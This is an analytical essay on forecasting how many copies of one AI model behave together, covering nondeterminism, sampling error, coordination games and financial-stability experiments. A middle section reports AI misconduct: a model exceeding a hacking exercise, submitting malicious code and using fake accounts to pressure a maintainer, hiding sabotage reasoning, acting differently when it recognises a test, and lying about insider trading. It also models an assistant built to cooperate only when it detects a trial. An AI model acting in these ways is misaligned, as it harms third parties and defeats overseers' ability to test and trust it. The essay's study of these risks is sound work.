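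The order changes mainly because a server processes many users' requests together and splits up its sums differently depending on how many there are. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server that gets exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same outputs. This means the main cause is not, as was commonly thought, that a graphics processor works on many things in parallel and its parts finish at unpredictable times.

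The researchers then rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix slowed the software down. A test load on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, soon adopted the same approach (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

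Few live services work this way, however. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output forced every request in the same batch through slower operations and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. It suggests this may be why people use the technique mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to the same size instead, which keeps most of the faster operations. *Vosti* (2026) points out that even with repeatable arithmetic, the result can change depending on how the server splits long prompts and which earlier calculations it reuses.

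Different wording doesn't always mean a different action. All the answers about Feynman, for example, gave the same city of birth. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in wording matter more for models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers ran four open models at temperature zero on twelve server set-ups, which differed in batch size and in the type and number of processors. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability nearly 6 percentage points higher than "have" on one set-up, but gave "have" a probability 0.01 points higher on another. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which keep fewer digits, practically eliminated the variation in accuracy.

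### Frequencies are enough for a crowd

An observer only needs to know how often the model invests when given the agents' inputs to forecast what share of a crowd will invest. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly for examining the whole distribution of a model's outputs instead of forcing a single repeatable output.

If the true frequency is p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard error of

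√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 runs and p near one half, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many runs, so 100 runs give an error of 5 points and 1,600 runs give 1.25 points.

The crowd itself also varies by chance. If N agents act independently with the same probability p, the forecast's typical error is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/N)).

After 400 runs, the forecast error is about 3 points for a crowd of 1,000 but 9.5 points for a group of 30. Nearly all the error for the small group comes from the agents' own randomness, so even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 9.1 points.

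A single run can be badly misleading when an action is common but not the usual one. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Someone who ran it only once would most likely have seen nothing wrong. At that rate, it takes 13 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Even after 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

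Rarer actions are even harder to forecast. Suppose a copy does something drastic once in 1,000 runs. A forecaster who runs it 400 times will miss this about two times in three, yet in a group of 1,000 copies, the chance that at least one will do it is 63 per cent. One such agent hardly affects a forecast of the group's average behavior, but it matters a great deal if the others might follow it.

### Agents that react to one another

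When agents can see what the others do, each agent's input depends on actions the others haven't taken yet, so running one copy is not enough to forecast the group.

Imagine 1,000 copies of a model that choose in each round whether to invest, after seeing what share invested in the round before. If that share was 50 per cent, each copy invests with probability 50 per cent. Each point above or below 50 raises or lowers the probability by three points, until it reaches 100 per cent or zero. If a forecaster tells a single copy that half the others have invested, and runs it 400 times, it will invest about half the time. The crowd is still unlikely to stay evenly divided, because any chance departure from 50 per cent triples on average each round, until every copy invests or none does.

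The even split won't last. If the copies choose at random in the first round, the share that invests will typically be 1.6 percentage points away from 50%. The copies' reactions triple this gap each round, to about 5 points in the second and about 15 in the third. Within a few more rounds, either everyone invests or no one does.

The forecaster can discover this in advance by running the whole group together, or by measuring how one copy responds to each share it might see and calculating the rest. The second method takes much less computation in this example, because a single number sums up what the others have done. If the agents exchange messages in ordinary language, there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the forecaster has to run the group.

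A run of the whole group counts as only one observation. It would take 400 runs, with 400,000 copies in total, to get within about 2.5 percentage points of the true chance that everyone ends up investing. The estimate would be close to one half, which doesn't help predict the next outcome. To predict that, the forecaster would have to reproduce every random choice the copies make, using the same random numbers and a server whose outputs are exactly repeatable. Repeatable output can therefore be essential when the copies react strongly to one another, though it adds little when they ignore one another.

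An observer who knows how the copies respond can instead wait for the result of the first round. If 52 per cent invest, the observer can be almost certain that everyone will invest in the end.

### Access to the model and its inputs

Access is easier when all the systems use the same model, because the observer needs only that one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect if all firms use the same algorithm, since the outcome then depends directly on one ranking of the candidates.

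In one of Hedden and Raghavan's examples, two firms have one job each, and there are three candidates. The first firm prefers A to B to C, and the second prefers A to C to B. If the first firm chooses first, A and C get jobs, but if the second firm chooses first, A and B get them. To forecast who won't get a job, an observer has to know both rankings and the order in which the firms hire. If both firms use the same ranking, the candidate at the bottom of it misses out whichever firm goes first. Hedden and Raghavan caution that even a shared algorithm isn't always fixed, because firms experiment with their algorithms, which may also involve chance.

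Having the model doesn't help much without the inputs. In the earlier example of the crowd with the shared error, suppose that half of the variance of s comes from the model's training and half, independently, from a report that the agents read that morning. A tester who knows θ and has measured the model's bias, but hasn't seen the report, will still typically be off by about 36 percentage points, compared with 44 for the outside analyst.

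#### A proposal for financial authorities

A central bank usually has neither the model nor the inputs. Danielsson and Uthemann say that supervisors now rely on long reports and database dumps from firms and conversations with their staff, which makes it hard to judge how firms would react to a new measure. They propose linking the authorities' AI systems directly to those of private firms. The authority's system would query each firm's system for its response to a possible intervention, add up the responses, feed the total back and repeat the process until it found the intervention's final effect.

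They compare this to the Bank of England's System-wide Exploratory Scenario, an exercise in which financial firms described how they would respond to a severe market shock. The automated version could be much faster, run for more than two rounds and burden firms less.

Feeding the answers back simulates the whole group, since each system can react to what the others would do. Querying a firm's own system also means the authority doesn't have to guess the firm's positions and instructions, as it would with only a copy of the weights. But this works only if the authority can query the version the firm uses, with its current inputs, often enough to estimate how often it gives each answer.

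The authority also needs to know which systems exist. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a registry in which firms would document every AI system they use for critical functions. It could show which firms rely on copies of the same model. They also discuss having firms train models on their own data and send the authority only the resulting parameters. The authority would then have the weights, but the data would stay private, so it would still lack many of the inputs.

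Some inputs don't exist until a crisis comes. Danielsson and Uthemann stress that nobody can know in advance how politicians and regulators will respond to the next crisis, partly because officials like to keep their intentions vague. An authority can include its own planned intervention in its questions to the model, but it can't specify what other governments will do.

The result of repeated questioning may also depend on what the authority tells the systems first. Suppose everyone in the investment game knows that θ = 0.6, and the systems respond as the theory assumes. If the authority first tells them that all the others will invest, they will all answer that they would invest too. If it first tells them that nobody will invest, they will all answer that they would stay out. In both cases, further rounds will not change their answers.

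This suggests running the procedure twice, once from each extreme. If agents are more likely to invest when more others do, two runs that settle on the same outcome rule out any other stable outcome. If the runs settle on different outcomes, the forecast depends on where the market starts, so the authority also needs evidence about the starting point. The two runs are similar to the repeated elimination in the investment game, which also narrowed the range around the cutoff from both ends.

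### Whether the trial resembles the real thing

Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal depends on systems giving accurate answers about what they would do. Their paper mentions an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its overseers. A system can also give a wrong answer without trying to deceive.

UK AISI's July incident led to some of the best evidence on this. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Anyone forecasting from the model's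 answers would have expected far fewer attacks.

Reading a model's reasoning may not solve the problem. In other tests by UK AISI, the model Mythos Preview sometimes reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. It did so in 65 per cent of the cases where it continued sabotage already under way, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models. An observer who saw only what the model told its users would have missed the sabotage, so it is safer to count what a model does.

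#### Recognizing a test

Counting a model's actions in a trial can also mislead, because the model may recognize the trial and act differently. In the replays, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in July, when the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its justifications for this conclusion were invalid.

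Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a test may not have made much difference to its behavior. In replays described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. A forecaster needs to know which, because improved training should also lower the rate outside the laboratory, while recognition of the test may not.

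Suppose a model attacks in 5 per cent of runs in which it thinks it is in a test and in 25 per cent of other runs. If it thinks so in 60 per cent of trials but only 10 per cent of real cases, the attack rate will be 13 per cent in trials and 23 per cent in real cases. This error of 10 points is the difference between the two attack rates (20 points) multiplied by the difference in how often the model thinks it is in a test (0.5), so there is no error if either difference is zero.

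More trials don't reduce this kind of error, because each new run has the same bias. Having many agents doesn't help either, because copies all err in the same direction. In a group of unrelated models, some might be more cautious in tests and others less, so their biases would partly cancel out.

Comparisons between models may carry over to real use better than absolute rates do. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it in scenarios simulated entirely by other language models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. If all three models recognize the simulation about equally often and react to it in the same way, this ranking should hold in real use, even if the rates don't. UK AISI had also switched off the filters that would normally block such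 attacks, so the rates measure what the model attempts rather than what it would achieve once released.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Good behavior is weaker evidence in that case, since the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested.

A model can distinguish a trial from a real case only if something in its input differs. If an agent reads a report, answers one question and stops, an insider can give a copy exactly the same text, so the copy can't distinguish the two. This is harder with an agent that spends hours browsing websites and writing to people, because the insider has to invent the replies and the copy may detect something wrong with them. Running a copy should therefore be most reliable for short decisions based on a fixed set of documents.

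### When the observer acts on the forecast

An observer who makes a forecast and keeps it secret does not affect the agents. But people usually want forecasts so that they can act on them, and whoever builds an agent may plan for that. (If the agents themselves can run copies, or can read the forecast, they may respond to it too.)

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to defect, in which case it takes all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a copy first, and hire the assistant only if the copy cooperates. The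 table shows the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice runs a copy first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always ran a copy, Bobble would always have the assistant cooperate. But then she could save the $7,000 by trusting the assistant without running a copy, which would tempt Bobble to have it defect. So in the equilibrium where they do business, both choose at random.

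Alice must trust blindly just often enough to leave Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, or 150 by defecting when she trusts blindly, so she trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and runs a copy the rest of the time. Bobble must also leave Alice indifferent between trusting blindly and running a copy. Running a copy costs her 7 and saves her 100 if the assistant would have defected, so it defects with probability 7 per cent. On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Neither would gain anything if Alice couldn't run a copy.

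The possibility of a forecast has thus changed how the assistant behaves. Lowering the cost of running a copy to 1 would reduce the assistant's defection rate to 1 per cent, but Alice would still run a copy 5/6 of the time.

The game also has equilibria in which Alice walks away. If she expects the assistant to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, running a copy isn't worth $7,000, so she never runs one, and Bobble has no reason to change the assistant's instructions. An outside analyst who knows all the payoffs and that Alice can run a copy can't tell from these facts alone whether she and Bobble will do business.

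Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant either can't tell when Alice is running a copy or can't react to it. Suppose instead that Bobble could build an assistant that cooperates when it recognizes a trial and defects otherwise. If it recognized more than one trial in six, it would earn Bobble more than 25 on average even if Alice always ran a copy first. Bobble would then never choose honest cooperation as long as there was any chance of Alice hiring the assistant, so Alice's best choice would be to walk away. If something in the trial gave it away, the assistant would recognize it in every run, so repeating the trial would help Alice only if recognition were partly random.

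#### An agent that randomizes

Alice's test is also much less useful if it reveals only how likely the assistant is to cooperate. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a similar game in their follow-up on unpredictable randomization. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot, which either makes a $40,000 profit for them to share equally or steals her money. For $2,000, she can learn how likely the robot is to do each, but not which it will do.

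Suppose Alice has paid for the test and finds that the robot cooperates 99 per cent of the time. She will still lend, because she expects to gain. Bob can therefore lower the probability to 100/120, or about 83 per cent, where her expected profit only just covers her expected loss. But then she can't recover the $2,000 she paid for the test. She foresees this and doesn't pay, so Bob does best with a robot that always steals, and Alice doesn't lend, just as if no test existed.

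The test becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot partially, without the robot detecting it. Partial trust yields $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it steals. After a test, she prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates with a probability of at least 75/85, or about 88 per cent. Bob earns more from full trust, so he doesn't set the probability lower than that. At 88 per cent, Alice expects to gain nearly $6,000, which is more than the test costs. Both then gain on average in an equilibrium where Bob usually sends this robot and occasionally sends one that always steals, while Alice sometimes pays for the test and sometimes gives partial trust without it.

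Secret randomness is a serious obstacle for someone facing a single agent. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where learning that a robot plays each move with probability 1/3 doesn't help anyone beat it. The randomness matters much less to someone forecasting a crowd, such as the copies that choose between two roads.

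## An experiment with thirty copies deciding whether to withdraw from a fund

Anand and colleagues simulated a mutual fund for a European Central Bank working paper, and their experiment tests both arguments. Every investor is a copy of the same model, and the experimenters control what information the copies receive. In one version, each copy is told exactly how strong the economy is, which the economists say should make the group harder to forecast. In the other, each copy gets its own slightly wrong reading.

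### How the experiment worked

As before, 30 of the fund's 50 investors may leave early. Leaving pays 1, and staying pays

2θ(50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where W is the number of other investors who leave and the fundamental θ lies between 0 and 1. Leaving is dominant when θ is below 0.5, and staying is dominant when θ is above about 0.76. Between these values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria.

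The investors were copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers sent a separate request for each investor, with the temperature at zero, and ran three rounds at each of 25 values of θ. Each copy decided once and could not communicate with the others. The instructions described the other investors only as active investors and did not say that they were copies of the same model.

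### When every copy knew θ

Below 0.5 all the copies left, and above 0.76 they all stayed, as the theory predicts. In between, some left and some stayed, although all had received the same text.

In both equilibria, all thirty copies make the same choice. At θ = 0.55, a copy earns more by staying if at most 13 others leave, and more by leaving if 14 or more do. If the copies split, those who left, those who stayed, or both would each have earned more by switching alone.

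The game also has an equilibrium in which investors choose at random, which would produce a split too. In that equilibrium, each investor withdraws with a probability of about 45 per cent at θ = 0.55 and about 92 per cent at θ = 0.7. The probability rises because a stronger economy makes staying more attractive, so more investors must withdraw before the two choices are equally attractive. The copies instead withdrew less often as θ rose.

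To find out why the copies disagreed, Anand and colleagues had a language model read each copy's reasoning and identify the belief about the others that decided its choice. At θ = 0.55, the copies that expected the others to settle on the best outcome for everyone stayed. The copies that expected the others to play safe, thought each of the others equally likely to stay or leave, or considered only the worst case all left. Each choice made sense given the belief behind it. For example, a copy that thinks the others are equally likely to stay or leave expects 14.5 withdrawals, slightly more than the number at which staying stops being worthwhile.

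Miscalculation does not explain why the copies disagreed. In a variant of the experiment, the researchers checked how many withdrawals each copy thought it would take to make staying a mistake. The copies' average answer was almost exactly right at eleven of the twelve values of θ tested. At the other value, θ = 0.55, the average was 13.6 and the correct answer was 13.3.

A later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), attributes the disagreement to the economic theory the model reasons with, which has no single answer for these values of θ. Several lines of argument therefore seem about equally good, and the tiny numerical differences between runs that remain at temperature zero can then decide which one a copy follows.

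The working paper also takes the disagreement as evidence that the copies were reasoning and not just retrieving a known solution from their training data. This doesn't seem to follow, because textbooks contain several solutions to games like this one, including choosing the best equilibrium, treating the others' choices as equally likely and guarding against the worst case. Copies that each retrieved one of these more or less at random would disagree in the same way.

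Fewer copies withdrew when the researchers removed all mention of funds from the instructions and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B". A tester who had used only this abstract version would therefore have predicted too few withdrawals from the fund. The researchers suspect that mentioning money triggers caution that the model learned in training. Describing the fund in dollars, without equations, made no clear difference.

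### When each copy had its own signal

In the second version, each copy saw θ plus an error that was equally likely to take any value between −η and η, where η was either 0.01 or 0.05.

The theory now predicts a single cutoff, at which an investor treats every number of other withdrawals from 0 to 29 as equally likely. It is the expected return of about 14 per cent found earlier, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.572. The share of investors whose signals fall below this cutoff is

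(0.572 − θ + η)/2η,

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. When η is 0.05, the predicted share is 97 per cent at θ = 0.525, 72 per cent at 0.55, 47 per cent at 0.575 and 22 per cent at 0.6.

Anand and colleagues report that the copies followed this pattern closely at both levels of noise. The disagreement about beliefs also disappeared. In the round they analysed at θ = 0.55, all 30 copies expected the others to leave if their signals fell below some cutoff.

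In that round, 16 copies left and 14 stayed. The researchers attribute the split to the copies' different signals, which is reasonable, but the theory predicts that 72 per cent would leave, which is 21 or 22 of the 30. If every copy had used a cutoff of 0.572, 16 or fewer would have left in only about one round in 40.

The round may have been unusual, or the copies may have used a lower cutoff. A cutoff of about 0.553 would produce sixteen withdrawals on average, and anything from about 0.54 to 0.57 fits reasonably well. This range includes 0.558, the cutoff for an investor who imagines that each of the others tosses a coin. One round of 30 decisions is too little data to tell these possibilities apart. The match across many values of θ is better evidence, though the theory predicts a split at only four of the 25 values when η is 0.05, and at only one when η is 0.01.

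#### Why the signals helped

The researchers' explanation is that private signals give the copies a common way to form expectations. Each copy can use its own signal to estimate what the others have seen, so a cutoff is the natural strategy.

But the copies may also have recognized a textbook problem. The instructions defined the signal as θ plus an error, in notation much like that of the academic literature, and some copies called it a global game in their reasoning. A model that has learned this literature has also learned that the problem has one accepted answer.

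Describing the signals in everyday language would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers did this only in the version where the copies knew θ. They expect more disagreement if the copies do not know how the signals arise. Real investors seldom know how other investors get their information.

The two versions also gave the copies different information about the other investors. The instructions with private signals stated that each investor had a signal and explained how the errors arose. The other instructions stated θ but did not say that every investor had been told it. A copy could assume so, since θ appeared among the rules of the game, but it could not be sure. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if the instructions stated that θ was common knowledge.

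### Agents that learn by trial and error

Anand and colleagues also filled the fund with much simpler agents that use Q-learning, a method already common in algorithmic trading. For each level of θ, a Q-learning agent keeps one estimate of the payoff from staying and one of the payoff from leaving. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chooses at random. After each choice, it moves the estimate for that action a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received. Before it has learned anything, it almost always chooses at random. After 500,000 rounds of training, it does so less than 1 per cent of the time.

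When these agents knew θ, they all left if it was below about 0.558 and all stayed if it was above, and this held when the researchers repeated the training. They behaved as if each of the others were tossing a coin. This is probably because the others do choose at random early in training, so each agent first learns the payoff from staying when about half of the others leave.

This cutoff is slightly lower than the 0.572 in the theory with private signals. If the other 29 investors each toss a coin to decide whether to leave, the number who leave is rarely far from 14 or 15. In the theory, an investor at the cutoff considers all 29 leaving just as likely as 14 leaving, and a run by all 29 is especially costly for anyone who stays.

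Q-learning agents share only a learning rule, and each finishes training with its own table of numbers, so they are not strictly copies. Yet they acted together, while thirty copies of R1 with identical instructions did not. Having the same weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting alike.

#### When the fund can default

The Q-learning agents did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund's investment pays 2, and otherwise it pays nothing. The average return is still 2θ, so the theoretical predictions don't change. The copies of R1 calculated with averages and behaved almost the same as before, but the Q-learning agents kept leaving until θ was about 0.85, well into the range where staying is dominant.

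The researchers attribute this to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose θ is 0.8, everyone stays, and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average. Each default lowers its estimate by a tenth, so five in a row bring it to 0.94. Leaving, which always pays 1, now looks better. Once the agent leaves, it rarely finds out how well staying would have paid, so it rarely corrects the mistake. Five defaults in a row have a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, but the agent gets thousands of chances in training. Each agent that leaves also lowers the payoff for those who stay.

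This can take a long time to appear. At θ = 0.8, the agents first learned to stay, and most switched to leaving only later. They switched sooner if they put more weight on recent payoffs. Someone who had observed only the early period would have predicted that the agents would keep staying.

Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, simulated a currency attack with Q-learning agents and trained them 1,000 times in each setting. The agents could settle on a crisis even when they had no information about the fundamental. Public information made them more cautious on average, which reduced the probability of a crisis, but it also made the cutoff they learned vary more between training runs. They also sometimes acted on irrelevant news, which economists call "sunspots", much as people do.

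Yang's result on public information is closer to what the economists' argument predicts than anything that happened in the fund. It also means that repeating the training many times shows an observer only how often groups learn each cutoff. To forecast a particular group, the observer needs the tables that group has learned.

### What the fund shows about each argument

The economists are right that common information made the copies' behavior less regular. When each copy had a private signal, the theory predicted fairly well how many would withdraw. When the copies all knew θ, the theory allowed two outcomes, and the copies' behavior matched neither of them.

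But the economists' argument is about groups whose members change their choices together, and the copies disagreed. If the copies choose independently, then, as in the earlier crowd with individual errors, the share who leave varies far less than if they all moved together.

In an interview for Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Sophia Kazinnik, one of the researchers, said that language models offer more stability but less predictability than Q-learning. This is true if "predictable" means that the group moves as one, but a group that reliably splits in half is also easy to forecast.

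The simplest form of the argument that one can forecast copies by running them fails here, because identical copies with identical inputs chose differently. An insider could still use the 90 decisions from three rounds at each θ to estimate how often the copies leave. If the copies choose independently, the typical error in forecasting the next round from this estimate would be at most 10.5 percentage points, or about three investors. Three rounds are too few to check that the choices are independent, and the error would be larger if something made all the copies in a round lean the same way.

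#### Repeating a bank run

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) provides a better test of whether repetition helps, with newer models. In its bank-run game, 15 depositors, all copies of one model, decide over up to twelve rounds whether to withdraw. They see how much the others withdrew in the previous round. The bank survives if everyone stays. In a second game, eight lenders decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower as the loans fall due. The researchers ran each game five times with each of seven models. The table shows how often the bank or borrower survived when the agents could not make binding promises.

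| Model | Bank survived | Borrower survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

For five of the seven models, the bank either failed in all five runs or survived in all five. Always forecasting failure would have been right in 27 of the 35 runs, and forecasting each model's usual outcome would have been right in 32. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the same runs were used to determine each model's usual outcome. Five runs per model is also a small sample. Even if the true chance of failure were only 55 per cent, the bank would fail five times in a row about one time in 20.

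One model's behavior is weak evidence of how another will behave, and even the same model can behave differently in a similar game. DeepSeek's copies saved the bank every time in the bank-run game but always ruined the borrower in the loan game. A financial authority that had tested them only on bank runs would have been badly wrong about how they would act on loans.

The bank-run game may also show what would happen if investors who were split, like those in the mutual fund, could see each other leave. Each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the remaining depositors a reason to follow. The instructions encouraged this by reminding depositors that heavy withdrawals may signal danger. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* found in simulations that runs were more likely, and faster, when depositors had more connections to one another. So copies that disagree when they decide only once may still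 all end up withdrawing if they can react to one another, as in the earlier example where each copy responded to the share that had just invested.

#### Other limits

The fund experiment used one model, now well over a year old, and 30 investors of the same kind. Kazinnik has said she would like to mix language models with Q-learning agents, as real markets probably do.

The number of agents may matter too. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, pairs of copies often coordinated well, but larger groups had more trouble. Groups of four to six played games in which two teams did better if they divided their choices in similar proportions. Eight of the eleven models tested scored below the worst symmetric equilibrium, even though the agents knew they were all copies. So telling the fund's investors that they were copies might not have been enough to make them coordinate.

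### Reasoning about others or extrapolating from the past

Unlike an insider who can run the agents, an outside analyst needs to know how they reach their decisions, because a forecast from theory works only if the agents reason roughly as the theory assumes.

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 agents that each decide whether to join a project. Joining pays more when more agents join and less when the announced cost is higher. Each cost has one equilibrium, which does not depend on earlier rounds. So agents that reason from the rules should do equally well whatever order the costs come in, while agents that extrapolate should do better when the costs follow a trend.

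The researchers used the same six costs in different orders. When costs rose steadily and agents depended only weakly on one another, GPT-5's typical distance from the equilibrium fell from 6.2 participants to 0.8 after it saw three earlier rounds. When costs swung up and down by smaller and smaller amounts and the agents depended more on one another, the distance fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly extrapolate.

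Other results make this less certain. A diverging pattern of jumps has no steady trend either, yet three earlier rounds of it cut the distance to the equilibrium from 17.2 to 3.3 when dependence was weak. Agents with no history were 6 to 17 participants away from the equilibrium, depending on the order of the costs, which they could not have known. Something other than extrapolation must have affected these results.

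Models may also respond to the type of game without working out its details. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), models from the older Qwen 2.5 family played a repeated game in which each player can contribute to a common pot. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not reduce their contributions in the final round when they knew it was the last. Teo concludes that they recognize a category of game and apply a fixed depth of reasoning to it. If R1 does something similar, that would explain why its copies agreed as soon as the instructions resembled a standard global game.

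Two studies also suggest that agents' beliefs may not reliably explain their choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs about an opponent became less accurate when they had to combine several steps of inference, and that the accuracy of those beliefs did not predict how often the models chose the best reply. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model's actions followed its beliefs closely when its opponent always cooperated or always defected, but much less closely when the opponent's strategy was harder to work out.

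The middle range of θ, where the copies of R1 disagreed, is also where it is hard for a copy to predict what the others will do. Each type of belief that the researchers identified there led to only one choice. This may overstate the link between belief and choice, because the model that read the copies' reasoning was given each copy's decision and asked to find the belief that explained it. A more direct test would be to tell copies how many others will leave. At θ = 0.55, copies that act on their beliefs should stay if the number is 13 and leave if it is 14.

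## When the agents can forecast one another

A copy would not have to guess how many others will leave the fund if it could find out by watching them or by running copies of them. It would then act on what it learned, and its action would become part of what the others learn.

### Watching the queue

In most global games, agents cannot see what the others are doing. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, point out that depositors often can, by looking at the queue outside the bank. In their model, the queue forms before the bank opens, and depositors join or leave until nobody wants to move. The fundamental θ is the bank's strength. The bank fails if A, the share of depositors in the queue, exceeds θ. Joining costs c and pays 1 if the bank fails.

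If depositors have only private signals about θ, there is one equilibrium however precise the signals are, and the bank fails when θ is below 1 − c. Now suppose that each depositor instead gets a private reading of A − θ, the amount by which the queue exceeds the bank's strength. The reading has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, independent of everyone else's. If depositors join when their reading is above a cutoff z, the share who join is

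Φ((A − θ − z)/σ).

The queue is steady when this share equals A.

When c and θ are both 0.5, one equilibrium is for depositors to join the queue on any reading above 0. If σ is 0.2 and 55 per cent of depositors happen to be in the queue, the readings average 0.05 and about 60 per cent of them are above 0. Once 60 per cent are queuing, 69 per cent have positive readings, and the queue then grows to 83, 95 and 99 per cent. A queue that starts at 45 per cent shrinks to almost nothing in the same way. If σ is 0.5, however, a queue of 55 per cent shrinks to 54, then 53, and eventually returns to 50.

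The difference lies in how many people each newcomer brings along. One more percentage point in the queue raises every reading by 0.01, which pushes at most 1/(σ√(2π)) percentage points of depositors over the cutoff. If this number is above 1, the queue can feed on itself. That requires the precision of the readings, 1/σ², to be above 2π, or σ to be below about 0.4. Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that agents can then coordinate on several equilibria. (The condition on γ for public signals contains the same 2π, because the peak of the normal curve sets the limit in both cases.)

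This means the economists' argument can also hold without a public signal. Each depositor has only a private reading with its own error, yet more accurate readings produce several equilibria.

The result is even starker when agents have separate private readings of θ and A. If every reading of A is off by less than 1/2, each threshold t between 0 and 1 has an equilibrium in which everyone joins when θ is below t and nobody joins otherwise. For example, if the error is at most 0.4, every agent reads A as at least 0.6 when all the others join and at most 0.4 when none do. Each agent can therefore tell which is happening and does best to go along, without using its reading of θ. An outside analyst cannot work out t from the payoffs, but could narrow it down with records of earlier runs.

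### Whether running a copy is like seeing the queue

An agent that runs copies of the others also gets a private estimate of what they will do. Two independent runs seem to be enough, since the share of runs in which the copy joins has a standard deviation of at most 0.35.

But a queue shows what people have done, given whatever they know, whereas a copy shows only what another agent would do with a given input. The agent running the copy therefore has to supply the other agent's private signal, which it usually does not have. If it supplies its own signal instead, it learns only what it would do itself, which is still a good forecast if the agents' errors are nearly all shared.

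*Observing Each Other's Observations in a Bayesian Coordination Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2015) comes closer to this situation by modeling signals about what others know. Two players both gain if they take a risky action together, but only in one state of the world. When that state occurs, the players' computers confirm it to each other with a chain of messages, until one gets lost. Each player sees how many messages its own computer sent. If the players see nothing else and play safe in the other state, they also play safe in this one, however many messages got through. If each also has a reliable enough private reading of the other's count, there are infinitely many more equilibria, which differ in how many messages the players require before they take the risk.

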